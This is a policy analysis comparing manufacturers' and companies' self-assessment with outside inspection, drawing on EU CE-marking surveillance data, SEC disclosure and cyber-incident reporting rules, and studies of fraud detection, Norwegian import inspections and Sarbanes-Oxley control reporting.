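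In spring 2025, customs and market surveillance authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four major marketplaces. They found that 55% broke the rules and that 84% of those they tested in a laboratory were dangerous. The second percentage can be higher because it covers only the products tested there, presumably the ones that looked worst.

Safety Gate alerts do not measure how often CE declarations are wrong. Authorities issued 4,671 alerts in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2022, but that number can rise either because more dangerous goods arrive or because inspectors look harder. More than a third of the alerts were about cosmetics, which do not carry a CE mark.

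### Where the usual percentages come from

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2017) put non-compliance at 32% for toys, 58% for electronics, 47% for construction products and 40% for protective equipment. People often cite these figures in arguments about CE marking. The Commission wrote the assessment to support the proposal that became the 2019 regulation. EU countries had reported how many inspections they made in each sector from 2010 to 2013 and how many found a fault, and the Commission calculated a weighted average of the national percentages.

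The label "electronics" is misleading because the 58% refers to the rules on electromagnetic interference and radio equipment. For mains-voltage equipment, where the main concern is burns and electrocution, the average was 34%.

The percentages also cover only inspections. The Commission warned that they might overestimate the average rate of non-compliance because authorities concentrate on areas where they expect to find violations. It said that nobody could quantify the share of non-compliant products precisely.

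This effect can be large. Suppose a market has 1,000 models of lamp, of which 100 are suspiciously cheap. Half of the cheap models are non-compliant, as are 5% of the other 900, so the true failure rate is 95 in 1,000, or 9.5%. An inspector with money for 100 tests might sensibly spend 80 on the cheap models and 20 on the others. She can expect to find 41 failures and report a failure rate of 41%, more than four times the true one, even if she makes no mistakes.

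Inspections can also understate how often declarations are wrong. An inspector who checks only the label on a toy duck will pass it even if its paint is full of lead. Error rates that count models rather than units sold also give a lamp that sold twelve units the same weight as one that sold a million.

The few estimates that don't rely on inspections are lower. The impact assessment cites studies from 2009 that put non-compliance at 10% to 20% for products under the EU's energy-efficiency rules, and at 5% to 10% for gas appliances. In a public consultation in 2016, 45% of respondents could not estimate the rate in their own sector, and the most common answer among the rest was 5% or less. Many respondents were manufacturers, who may have understated non-compliance in their own industries.

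None of the four percentages measures self-assessment alone, but the 34% for mains-voltage equipment comes closest because manufacturers always assess that equipment's conformity themselves. Most protective equipment needs a type examination by an outside body, and many construction products also need outside assessment.

Comparing sectors also doesn't show which method works better. The Commission sorted 30 product groups by the share of inspections that found a fault. Lifts, pressure equipment and measuring instruments, which mostly need a notified body, were in the best group, at 17% or less. But the worst group, at more than 50%, included both fireworks and civil explosives, which also need a notified body, and radio equipment, most of which manufacturers assess themselves.

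### Paperwork faults and dangerous ones

The headline non-compliance figures combine marking faults, such as a CE mark that rubs off, with safety faults, such as a product that gives people electric shocks. Recent joint campaigns, which the Commission funds and national authorities carry out, make it possible to partly separate the two.

The European Commission's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances* reports that authorities from 13 countries picked 173 cheap items, including USB fans, garden lights and toasters, at an average price of €10, and tested them for substances such as lead and certain plasticisers. The law restricting these substances leaves manufacturers to determine whether their own products comply. Of the 173 products, 91 failed. Eighty-six failed in the laboratory and 41 had problems with their markings or documents, so 36 must have failed on both counts and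 only five on paperwork alone. Of the 69 products bought online, 49 failed the laboratory tests, compared with 37 of the 104 from physical shops.

The table below includes two more campaigns from the same round. The European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026) covers toys that might disrupt other radio signals, and its *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) covers barbecues, stoves and camping cookers. The three older campaigns come from the 2017 impact assessment.

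| Products | Year of campaign | Number tested | Any fault | Fault in the product itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop power supplies | 2012–13 | 136 | 77% | 44% |
| Solar panel inverters | 2014 | 55 | 91% | 67% |
| Drones | 2015 | 79 | 92% | 51% |
| Cheap electronic products | 2025 | 173 | 53% | 50% |
| Radio-controlled toys | 2025 | 88 | 81% | 60% |
| Gas appliances | 2025 | 74 | 73% | 42% |

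Paperwork faults inflate the totals, in some cases by a lot, but at least four products in ten failed a technical test in every campaign. A notified body had to assess the gas appliances before they went on sale, so outside assessment did not prevent technical failures either.

A technical fault is not necessarily dangerous. The laptop power supplies and solar inverters had failed tests for electrical interference, which is more likely to disrupt radio reception than to hurt anyone. Most of the cheap electronic products that failed had too much lead or cadmium in their solder, which matters mainly when people recycle or dump the products.

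The European Commission examined 38,946 investigations for which authorities had entered a level of risk in a shared database between 2008 and 2016. Authorities had found a serious risk in 6%, a high risk in 16%, a medium risk in 22%, a low risk in 32% and no violation in the rest. They do not enter all their inspections, so these shares may not be typical. Low risk was also the most common rating for gas appliances. The European Commission reports that, of the 54 that failed, authorities rated 37 as low risk and five as high or serious, with a few assessments still to come.

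Other campaigns found far higher failure rates. PROSAFE (2022), an association of market surveillance officials, reported that 57 of 60 portable room heaters had failed, most of them for more than one reason. Heaters are mains-voltage equipment, so their manufacturers had assessed them without an independent body. PROSAFE cautioned that the results reflected targeted efforts. EU Reporter's *EU product safety rules* reported that only 15 of 89 swings, climbing frames and activity towers complied with the safety standards. The faults included gaps that could trap a child's head or neck. Authorities had chosen these products because they already had concerns about them.

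Failure rates can vary widely depending on how products are chosen. Il Tempo's *Tests of fridges show positive results* (2026) describes a test of 18 household fridges from 14 brands, which authorities chose through market research. Seventeen fridges met the EU's requirements on energy use, noise and volume, and the result for the other was unclear. Three models failed at first, but two of them passed after further checks, so some failures in campaigns with only one round of testing may be false alarms. Fridge manufacturers also assess their own products under these rules. The European Commission's *Market surveillance campaign finds gas cartridges and LPG cylinders are safe* (2025) reports that a 2025 campaign found no general problem with gas cartridges and cylinders either.

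These tests suggest that self-declaration works tolerably for established fridge brands and badly for €10 gadgets sold online. A single failure rate for all CE-marked products, even if someone managed to measure it, would obscure this difference.

It is also unclear how many of the failures are honest mistakes. The European Commission's *REFIT Evaluation* (2017) reports what 239 respondents to the 2016 consultation saw as the main reason that products broke the rules. A third chose a deliberate attempt to exploit the market at the lowest cost, 27% chose ignorance of the rules, and smaller groups chose technical inability, unclear rules or carelessness. These are opinions about other people's motives, but they suggest that better information would help only some of the offenders.

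Almost half the respondents also thought that market surveillance was too weak to deter violations in their sector, and the low number of checks supports this view. The EU had about 1.2 million manufacturers of industrial products at the time of the impact assessment. At the 2024 rate of roughly 46,000 checks a year, inspectors would reach the average manufacturer about once every 26 years, even if they checked no imports.

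### Tougher checks, same procedure

The European Commission judged in 2022 that the common framework had made the EU's product laws more consistent. Most of its evidence was the opinion of those who work with the system. For example, 84% of the 207 respondents to one question thought that harmonised standards were an effective way to meet the law. On safety, the Commission used Safety Gate data, but conceded that online sales and differences between national authorities strongly affect what gets reported. It did not measure how often declarations are wrong, and it left out market surveillance, which had been reviewed separately.

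Industry representatives told the evaluators that Module A was fair to manufacturers when combined with effective market surveillance. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, concluded in April 2026 that the problem was enforcement rather than the rules.

The 2022 evaluation found the framework outdated in two ways. It relied too much on paper, and it focused on when a product first goes on sale, although somebody may later repair or rebuild it. The EU has since begun to introduce digital product passports, which will hold product information online. For toys, a regulation adopted in 2025 replaces the declaration of conformity with a passport after a transition of several years. A parent will then be able to look up the manufacturer's claim about the duck, but the technical file will stay private.

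The way the EU produces standards is also changing. In June 2026, the EU's legislators agreed that the Commission may write its own "common specifications" for certain products if the standards bodies fail to deliver, Ashton reports. Manufacturers could use these to show that they comply. Industry groups had objected to the plan. Under the deal, only as a last resort can the Commission act without first asking the standards bodies, and the power is limited to 48 months. The Commission has also proposed a wider reform to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene*, a Romanian news report.

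The largest change would be the European Product Act, a package that revises the common framework and the rules on market surveillance. In March, the European Commission (2026) told the Parliament to expect it in the third quarter of the year. By September there was a draft that would make online marketplaces liable, charge a fee to fund market surveillance and centralise some enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026). Businesses may oppose the fee, since 56% of those that responded to the 2016 consultation strongly disagreed with charging firms for inspections. In the autumn, Hospodářské noviny reported that the Commission still intended to present the act within weeks.

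The changes reported so far would tighten the checks on manufacturers but still let them determine whether their own products comply. Ashton points out that the Commission scheduled its evaluation of the 2019 regulation, which the changes would replace, for the end of 2026, after the planned date of the proposal.

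## What does securities regulation show about disclosure without official approval?

A company that sells shares to the American public must tell investors a great deal about itself, but no federal official decides whether the shares are a good buy. Congress extended this duty to more companies in 1964, and their investors seem to have benefited. The disclosures are public, unlike the technical file behind a CE mark, and investors who lose money because of a false disclosure can sue. The system works less well when a company must decide whether bad news is important enough to disclose. By one estimate, about two in three corporate frauds go undetected.

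### A regulator that does not judge the investment

Before 1933, regulation of share sales came mainly from the states. Kansas passed a law in 1911 that let its bank commissioner ban an offering if he thought its terms were unfair or the company did not promise investors a fair return. Many states followed with their own laws. Lawyers call this approach merit review, because an official judges the investment itself before anyone can buy it.

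The mistakes of merit review are easier to see than its successes. In December 1980, Massachusetts officials barred ordinary investors in the state from Apple's first public offering because they considered it too risky. Critics still cite that decision, while the worthless shares that state officials kept off the market get little attention. In 1996 Congress ended the states' power to review the merits of shares listed on the main national exchanges.

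Congress rejected merit review for the federal government in the Securities Act of 1933. The Act requires a company making a public offering to file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for buyers. The statement must cover matters such as the company's accounts, its business, its directors' pay and how it will use the money. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask questions and demand more detail, and the company may not complete any sales until the statement takes effect. The SEC can block a statement for being incomplete or misleading, but not because the business looks hopeless. A company with no product and an overpaid founder may therefore sell its shares if the prospectus makes both facts clear.

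The prospectus must also warn buyers that the SEC has not approved the shares, and anyone who tells them otherwise commits a crime. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, a July 2026 speech, SEC chair Paul Atkins said that Congress had not wanted to replace investors' judgement with regulators'.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and made disclosure continuous. Companies listed on an exchange must publish regular accounts and report certain important events on Form 8-K as they happen. They must also send shareholders information before votes, and their directors and officers must report their own trades in the company's shares.

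### What stands behind the disclosure

The SEC does not audit companies, so it relies on others to catch false statements. An outside accountant audits the annual accounts, but much of a prospectus or annual report is unaudited, including most of what the company writes about its future.

The 1933 Act adds unusually strict liability for public offerings. If the registration statement misstated or left out a material fact, investors who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone lied or was careless. They can also sue the directors and the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly and had good reason to believe the statement. The accountants have a similar defence for the accounts they audited. Bankers question a company hard before they sell its shares because they may have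 to show a court what they asked.

A broader fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers statements that affect later trading. The SEC can enforce it, and so can private investors, who generally have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. An investor who lost $2,000 has little reason to sue alone, but a class action combines thousands of such claims. The company or its insurer usually pays, so current shareholders bear part of the cost of compensating the defrauded investors, and the executive who wrote the false statement may pay nothing.

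These safeguards work best when someone has made a statement, and less well when a company stays silent because it has decided it has nothing to report.

### Probability times magnitude

The Supreme Court set the reasonable-investor test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). Under that test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information (Block 2025, *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*). A company must disclose a material fact only when a rule calls for it or when omitting it would make something else the company has said misleading.

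The test is harder to apply to events that may never happen. In 1977 and 1978, the manufacturer Basic Incorporated publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it was. It then agreed to one, and shareholders who had sold too early sued. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that merger talks become material only once both sides have agreed on price and structure. It held that materiality depends on both the probability of an event and its magnitude for the company.

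Suppose a company worth $1 billion learns that a regulator may ban its best-selling product, which would cost it $300 million. If its lawyers put the chance of a ban at 20%, the expected loss is $60 million, or 6% of the company's value, and most investors would want to know. If they put the chance at 1%, the expected loss is $3 million, or 0.3%, and the company may well decide to say nothing. (The figures are invented, and the court did not prescribe multiplication or set a cut-off. A 1% chance of bankruptcy might still be material.)

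The two cases differ only in the lawyers' opinion. Two honest lawyers could disagree by this much, and an executive whose bonus depends on the share price has a reason to prefer the more optimistic one. An outsider could easily check the arithmetic but would struggle to check the 1%.

When an American company decides that a threat is immaterial, there is also usually no public record of the decision, so investors don't learn that the company considered the question. By contrast, a British company that departs from the governance code has to declare the departure, and a toy manufacturer must at least have a file that an inspector can ask for.

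Companies may soon get to make more of these decisions. Some SEC rules require companies to disclose particular facts whether or not they are material. Atkins said in July that letting companies leave out any item they judge immaterial might be helpful, as some companies had suggested. He complained that companies often keep a disclosure just because it appears in a competitor's filings.

### Four business days to report a cyberattack

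Under the SEC's (2023) cybersecurity rule, a company that determines that a cyber incident is material must report it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days. The report must describe the material aspects of the incident and its impact on the company, and the company must amend the report when missing information becomes available.

The four days start when the company makes its determination, which may be well after it discovers the attack. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding but sets no deadline. Among companies that reported, the median time from detection to disclosure was 4.5 business days, and nearly half filed within four, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). These figures leave out companies that decided they had nothing to report.

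At first, companies reported more than the SEC wanted. Seventeen used Item 1.05 in its first five months, and many said the attack had not materially affected their finances. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, the SEC official in charge of corporate disclosure, asked companies to use Item 8.01, a voluntary category for "other events", for attacks that were immaterial or whose materiality they had not yet decided. Jenner & Block's *The SEC's Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* quotes him as saying that investors would otherwise find it hard to tell which cases were serious.

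Companies took the advice: over the rest of 2024, nine used Item 1.05, while 28 used Item 8.01, up from six earlier in the year. By May 2026 Debevoise had counted 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, with five in both groups, according to the compliance website ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). Few of the voluntary reports were followed by a finding that the attack was material.

Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger count, reported in *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy*. They used a language model to label almost 293,000 filings from January 2022 to June 2026 and found 309 about cyber incidents, of which 48 used Item 1.05. Since the rule took effect, about two thirds of cyber incident filings have used an item other than 1.05. The model sometimes mislabels filings, so the proportion matters more than the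 exact numbers.

American exchanges list about 4,700 companies, so Debevoise's 29 amount to roughly one company in 160 over nearly two and a half years. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) considered the first year's total far lower than one might have expected, given the growing risk of attacks. Perhaps most attacks don't matter much to investors, or perhaps companies decide doubtful cases in their own favor. The filings can't settle this, because that would require examining the attacks companies didn't disclose.

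Some older evidence on those cases comes from *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne in CLS Blue Sky Blog. It covers attacks from 2010 to 2015, when SEC guidelines already called for companies to disclose material ones. When a company disclosed an attack promptly, its shares lost an average of 0.72% in the following month, compared with 3.56% when it kept quiet and outsiders later discovered the attack. Companies that stayed silent most often argued that the attack was immaterial.

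This comparison exaggerates the problem if outsiders mostly discover the big attacks, because the many small ones that stay hidden are left out of the average. Investors may also have been punishing companies for hiding the attacks. The researchers partly answered this second objection by using an index of severity based on the type of data and the number of records stolen, and they also found with this index that companies had hidden the worse attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) later found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it where state law clearly required disclosure than where it was left to their discretion.

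The reports that companies do file often lack detail. Of the first 26 companies to use Item 1.05, only nine ever identified a material impact, seven of them in their first report. *Cyber Disclosure* (2024), a post on a legal news site, summarises a review by the law firm Paul Hastings of 75 disclosures from 48 companies, in which companies described the material impact of fewer than 10% of the incidents.

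In July 2024 AT&T reported that hackers had stolen call and text records covering nearly all its customers. It had not yet determined whether the theft was likely to have a material effect on its finances. SEC staff asked why it had reported the theft under Item 1.05, which is for material cybersecurity incidents, and rejected its view that an incident could be material without having any material impact to describe. They also asked for more detail on what the hackers had taken and how. This kind of staff review is a useful check, but it begins only when a company files something.

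The SEC can punish misleading reports, though slowly. Flagstar, a bank, told investors in January 2021 that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer information in a recent attack. According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that the attackers had taken names, Social Security numbers and account balances. In December 2024 Flagstar agreed to pay $3.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also found that Flagstar's procedures did not specify who should decide whether an incident was material or what they should consider.

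That case concerned the older rules. As of May 2026 the SEC had not brought a case over a late or inadequate report under Item 1.05. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims in the SEC's best-known cybersecurity case, against the software company SolarWinds, and the agency dropped the rest in November 2025.

The future of Item 1.05 is uncertain. In January 2026 Atkins invited comments on reforming the SEC's wider disclosure rules. Five financial trade groups replied in April with SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026), the groups want the SEC to abolish Item 1.05 and return to the general principle that companies should disclose material incidents. If the SEC keeps the item, they want explicit legal protection for what companies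 disclose about cybersecurity.

The SEC has apparently not taken up the idea. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), a law firm's survey from late November, describes proposals on executive pay, quarterly reports and shareholder resolutions, and one that would exempt many companies from needing an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. Companies still use Item 1.05. The bank River Financial reported under it on 25 June 2026 and then amended its report three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a company that sells filing data.

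### Did mandatory disclosure help investors?

Economists have argued about the value of the 1933 and 1934 Acts for more than sixty years. George Stigler's *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964) compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues after the Second World War. Buyers had generally done badly relative to the market in both periods, and Stigler found little sign that the SEC had improved their returns. George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) compared companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had published their sales before the 1934 Act with companies that had not. If the Act gave investors valuable information, it should have mattered more for the second group, but Benston found no measurable benefit.

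This scepticism rested on a theory that market incentives alone can produce disclosure. A company that wants a good price for its shares has a reason to promise information, and shareholders can sue if it breaks the promise. Information that a company does not publish is probably not worth the cost of producing, or would mainly help its competitors.

The legal historian Joel Seligman replied in *The Historical Need for a Mandatory Corporate Disclosure System* (1983). He pointed to evidence that companies before 1933 had hidden important facts, such as what they paid their underwriters and insiders, and that neither state law nor the exchanges had stopped them. He also criticised the statistical studies. The companies Benston studied, for example, already had to meet the New York Stock Exchange's disclosure rules, so they may have had the least to gain from a federal law.

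Stigler's method had a more basic weakness, because the 1920s and the 1950s differed in too many ways for anyone to attribute a change in returns, or the lack of one, to a single law. A better test would compare companies that the law affected with similar companies that it did not affect, over the same period.

Until 1964, many companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange, were exempt from some or all of the disclosure rules. That year, Congress passed the Securities Acts Amendments, which applied the rules to those with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders (later 500). Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005) studied what happened to these companies' share prices in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*. They built their own dataset from old copies of the financial newspaper *Barron's*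 and eleven other publications, because no electronic records existed for these shares.

Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) distinguished four kinds of disclosure: registration with the SEC, regular financial reports, information for shareholder votes, and reports on insiders' holdings and trades.

| Companies | Number at the start of 1963 | Kinds of disclosure before the law | Kinds expected after it |
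|---|---|---|---|
| Over the counter, large enough for the law, not yet reporting | 240 | 0 | 4 |
| Over the counter, large enough for the law, already reporting | 738 | 2 | 4 |
| Over the counter, too small for the law, not reporting | 124 | 0 | 0 |
| Over the counter, too small for the law, already reporting | 94 | 2 | 2 |
| Listed on the New York or American exchange | 1,915 | 4 | 4 |

If investors valued the new information, the 240 companies that went from no disclosure to all four kinds should have gained the most. The law gave investors no new reason to revalue the listed companies.

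The first test covered the ten weeks around the SEC's announcement that a company had begun to comply. Shares in the 562 companies that complied returned about 3.5% more than the researchers' model predicted from the performance of similar listed companies. The announcement dates depended on when each company's financial year ended, so a market-wide rise in one month could not explain the result. But about a third of the larger companies did not begin to comply in this period, so some of the 3.5% may reflect what investors inferred about managers who were willing to comply.

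The second test ran from January 1963, before Congress passed the law, to November 1965, by which time most companies had to comply. The 240 most affected companies returned between 11.5% and 22.1% more than comparable listed companies, depending on the model. The gap stopped growing over the following 58 weeks, when there was almost no further news about the law. It should have kept growing if over-the-counter shares had simply been doing well in those years.

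The larger result depends on statistical adjustment. Small companies and companies whose shares have recently done well, for instance, can do better or worse than the market for reasons unrelated to disclosure, so the researchers corrected for such patterns. Without those corrections, the most affected companies still did better than the listed ones, but by too little to rule out chance. The 3.5% result does not depend on the corrections in this way.

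Even if the gains were real for shareholders, they may not have made the country richer. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million to its shareholders, but its managers divert $10 million through generous contracts with their own relatives. The shares are then worth $90 million. New reports expose the contracts, the managers cut them to $3 million, and the shares rise to $97 million, a gain of nearly 8%. The shareholders gain $7 million, but the managers and their relatives lose the same amount.

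Disclosure would create some wealth if the managers had wasted the money. If they spent $10 million on a palatial office that was worth only $4 million to them, giving it up would save the shareholders $10 million and cost the managers $4 million. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain was new wealth and how much was transferred from managers to shareholders. But they found that sales and income grew faster at the most affected companies than at the listed ones, which suggests that the affected companies were better run and not just fairer to their shareholders.

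The same rules may not suit very small companies. Greenstone and colleagues cite Bushee and Leuz, who studied a similar extension of the rules in 1999 to companies worth about $9 million on average. Many left the market rather than comply, and they lost between 6% and 25% of their value when they decided to leave. The typical company in the 1964 study's most affected group was several times larger and could spread the cost of compliance more widely.

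### Most fraud probably goes undetected

Neither higher share prices nor a low number of detected frauds shows that disclosures are true. The number may be low because companies are honest or because fraud goes undetected. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales avoided this problem in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024).

The study used the collapse of the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors in 2002, whether or not they had done anything wrong, and the new auditors, investors and journalists had good reason to look closely at these companies' books. A larger share of earlier frauds should therefore have come to light at these companies than at others.

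Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investigators find fraud at nine in every hundred former Andersen clients but at only three in every hundred other companies. If both groups commit fraud equally often, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of it. The method would mislead if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, but the researchers looked for signs of this and did not find that it explained the result. If the new auditors also missed some frauds, the share that ordinary scrutiny catches is even lower than estimated.

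Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about one fraud in three comes to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in any given year. They put the annual cost at 1.6% of the value of American shares. These companies had audited accounts, and both the SEC and private investors could sue them, so a lot of deception persists even when disclosure has strong legal backing.

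*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), an earlier study by the same researchers, examined who exposed the known frauds at large companies between 1996 and 2004. The SEC exposed about 7% of them, auditors about 10%, and employees, who may have seen the real figures, 17%.

### Harm to people who don't own shares

Share prices are a reasonable measure of whether disclosure helps investors, but they are a poor measure of whether it protects other people, because harm to others lowers a company's share price only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it.

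Suppose a chemical company worth $500 million contaminates its neighbours' wells and does $80 million of harm. If investors expect the courts to make it pay in full, its value should fall by $80 million, or 16%. If the harm is just as great but the illnesses will take twenty years to appear and nobody will be able to trace them to the factory, investors may expect the company to pay only $2 million, and its value falls by 0.4%. In the second case, a $10 million filter that prevented the leak would also have lowered the share price, because investors would have expected it to save the company only $2 million.

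Share price reactions to cyberattacks are hard to interpret for the same reason. Block studied 54 reports under Item 1.05 from 36 companies, some of which were probably updates on the same attack. From the day before the report to five trading days after it, the companies' shares fell by an average of 3.07%. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by an average of 7.49%, while shares in larger ones rose by 0.43%. Block did not subtract movements in the wider market, so the small rise may not be a response to the reports. Even a more careful measurement would show only how much investors expected to lose from the attacks. A large company can lose millions of customers' records without its shares moving much, even though those customers may spend years dealing with fraud.

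Materiality has the same limit, by design. Atkins argues that information is material only if it helps investors assess their financial returns, so a company can honestly judge that a danger to the public is immaterial.

A law on critical infrastructure uses a different trigger for reporting. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes a pending rule that would require companies in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare to report substantial cyber incidents to a federal cybersecurity agency. An incident could count as substantial because it seriously affected safety or disrupted operations, even if investors would not care. The company would still make the first judgement, because the 72-hour reporting deadline would run from when it reasonably believes that such an incident has occurred. Other parts of the government were reviewing the rule in October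 2026, and it will probably take effect in early 2027.

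## Where firms and outsiders judged the same thing, who was more accurate?

Outsiders usually find more faults than firms report, but they also miss many. In a randomised experiment in Norway, officials found violations at 54% of the firms they visited, while 30% of similar firms reported violations when they filled in the same form themselves. In the United States, auditors must check many companies' assessments of their own financial controls, yet most companies that later had to correct their accounts had received a favourable audit opinion on those controls. In 2008, an American regulator looked for a fair comparison for electrical goods but found none.

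To compare the accuracy of firms and outsiders, we need cases where both judged the same thing, or two groups of firms that differ only in who did the judging. The high failure rates that EU inspectors report for CE-marked products don't show who is more accurate, because an outside laboratory might have passed some of the same products.

### Norway's importers

In 2007 Norway's environmental agency began to enforce its rules on hazardous substances in imported goods, which it had barely policed before. Customs records listed about 2,000 firms that imported electronics, toys, construction products and similar goods from Asia, but the agency knew little about which of them broke the rules. It could check only a couple of hundred a year, so it picked them at random. Kjetil Telle, an economist at Norway's statistics office, helped design the scheme as an experiment, without the firms knowing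 they were in one. He reported the results in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012).

Some firms got a visit from an official, who filled in a form of about eight pages. It covered what the firm knew about the rules, which hazardous substances its products contained and how it handled waste. Other firms got the same form to fill in and post back. An official at the agency then read each form and decided whether the firm had broken a rule.

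The agency made 114 visits and collected 420 self-completed forms in the three rounds up to 2010. Visits were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had similar violation rates. But visits found violations at 54% of firms, and self-audits at 30%. This gap of 24 percentage points is too large to be luck, and it widened slightly when Telle adjusted for the year and the type of firm. (Telle writes that "80 percent fewer" firms had violations under self-audits, but 30% is 44% less than 54%.) The journal version, Telle (2013), reaches the same conclusion.

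The experiment tests only part of self-assessment, because an official made the determination in both groups and only the person collecting the facts differed. If a firm wrote that its toys contained no banned substances, the official reading the form had little other evidence, while an official in the warehouse could ask to see the supplier's paperwork. So the whole gap comes from facts that did not reach the agency. A firm that also made the determination could make errors of judgement as well.

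Still, three firms in ten reported something that counted against them. If the officials who visited found every violator, the forms identified more than half of them, presumably at a much lower cost. The officials may have missed some, in which case the true violation rate was above 54%.

The main weakness is that the agency did not record how serious each violation was. Firms may have left out trivial lapses or the violations the agency most wanted to know about. Telle attributes the gap to evasion, but concedes that some firms may not have known the rules and that visits and forms may turn up different kinds of violation.

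Telle also reports that the following year the agency found violations at 26% of the firms it had already checked, compared with 41% of those it had not. A visit cut the later violation rate by about 28 percentage points and a self-completed form by about 12, so filling in the form apparently led some firms to fix problems. A letter warning firms that the agency would check more of them had no effect. Telle suspects this was because the agency normally starts with a warning, so a firm could wait until it was caught before complying.

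### When management and the auditor agree

Section 404(a) of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, requires the management of every public company to assess each year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. Section 404(b) requires the auditor of a larger company to test those controls and publish an opinion, known as an attestation. Both judgements concern the last day of the financial year, as does the declaration under the UK's Provision 29. Management may not call the controls effective if they have a "material weakness", meaning a flaw that could let a significant error into the accounts.

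Management and the auditor judge the same controls on the same day, but it is hard to tell from their published conclusions who was more accurate, because those conclusions almost never differ. The SEC found only two disagreements when it checked recent filings for a rule proposal in May 2026. It did not find this surprising, because each side hears about the other's discoveries before either publishes. If the auditor finds a weakness in November, management will normally report it too, and the reader can't tell who found it. An earlier study by the SEC's staff concluded that auditors' testing had generally brought out deficiencies that management had not disclosed.

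Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts, which means publishing corrected figures for an earlier period. They included only companies that could be shown to have had weak controls when they published the wrong figures. Just 32.4% of these companies had reported a weakness at the time. The others had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had not contradicted them. The share that reported a weakness fell over time, even as companies and auditors gained experience with the new rules.

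Other research gives similar figures. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, cites a 2023 study of companies that had to restate their accounts. Auditors had given 34% of them an adverse opinion on their controls before the problem became public. The other 66% had a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised only afterwards. Auditors did no better with fraud. In another study that GAO cites, they had reported material weaknesses before 36 of 127 fraud cases (28%).

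These figures make auditors look worse than they are, because a company that fixes its controls in time may never need to restate. Suppose 100 companies have a serious weakness, and auditors spot it at 60 of them. Fifty of the 60 fix it, and the other ten end up restating. Of the 40 companies whose weakness the auditors missed, 20 restate. A researcher who studies the 30 restatements will find that auditors gave a warning in only a third of them, although they caught 60% of the weaknesses. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

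However, Rice and Weber's other results suggest that some companies left weaknesses unreported because it suited them. Companies were less likely to report weaknesses if they needed to raise money or paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. An auditor who sells the client other services may therefore be a less useful outsider. Companies were more likely to report weaknesses if they had recently changed managers or auditors, or if the auditor had put in more work. Clients of the largest audit firms reported fewer weaknesses, but the researchers trust this result less because auditors influence whether a company restates.

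A follow-up study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined what happened to companies that did not report weak controls. It covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, of which 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News. The American Accounting Association reports that the researchers found no sign that anyone enforced the duty to report weaknesses, even when the misstatement was probably deliberate. Penalties were more likely for restating companies that had reported weak controls beforehand than for those that had not.

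### Companies that don't need the auditor's opinion

Congress and the SEC have exempted more and more companies from the auditor's attestation. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands never had to get one, and Congress made their exemption permanent in 2010. In 2012 it exempted "emerging growth companies", which are mostly young, for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with low revenue. All of these companies must still assess their own controls, so researchers can compare self-assessment with and without an auditor's check.

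The SEC's figures differ by group. The first percentage column covers financial years 2021 to 2024, and the second covers 2021 to 2023.

| Companies | Auditor's opinion required? | Management called the controls ineffective | Company restated its accounts for a material error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Yes | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Middle-sized | Yes, for most | 15.7% | 4.8% |
| Smallest | No | 41.8% | 5.4% |

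The restatement figures leave out emerging growth companies, which restated far more often, at 14.7%. But an accounting problem at shell companies in 2021 inflated that rate.

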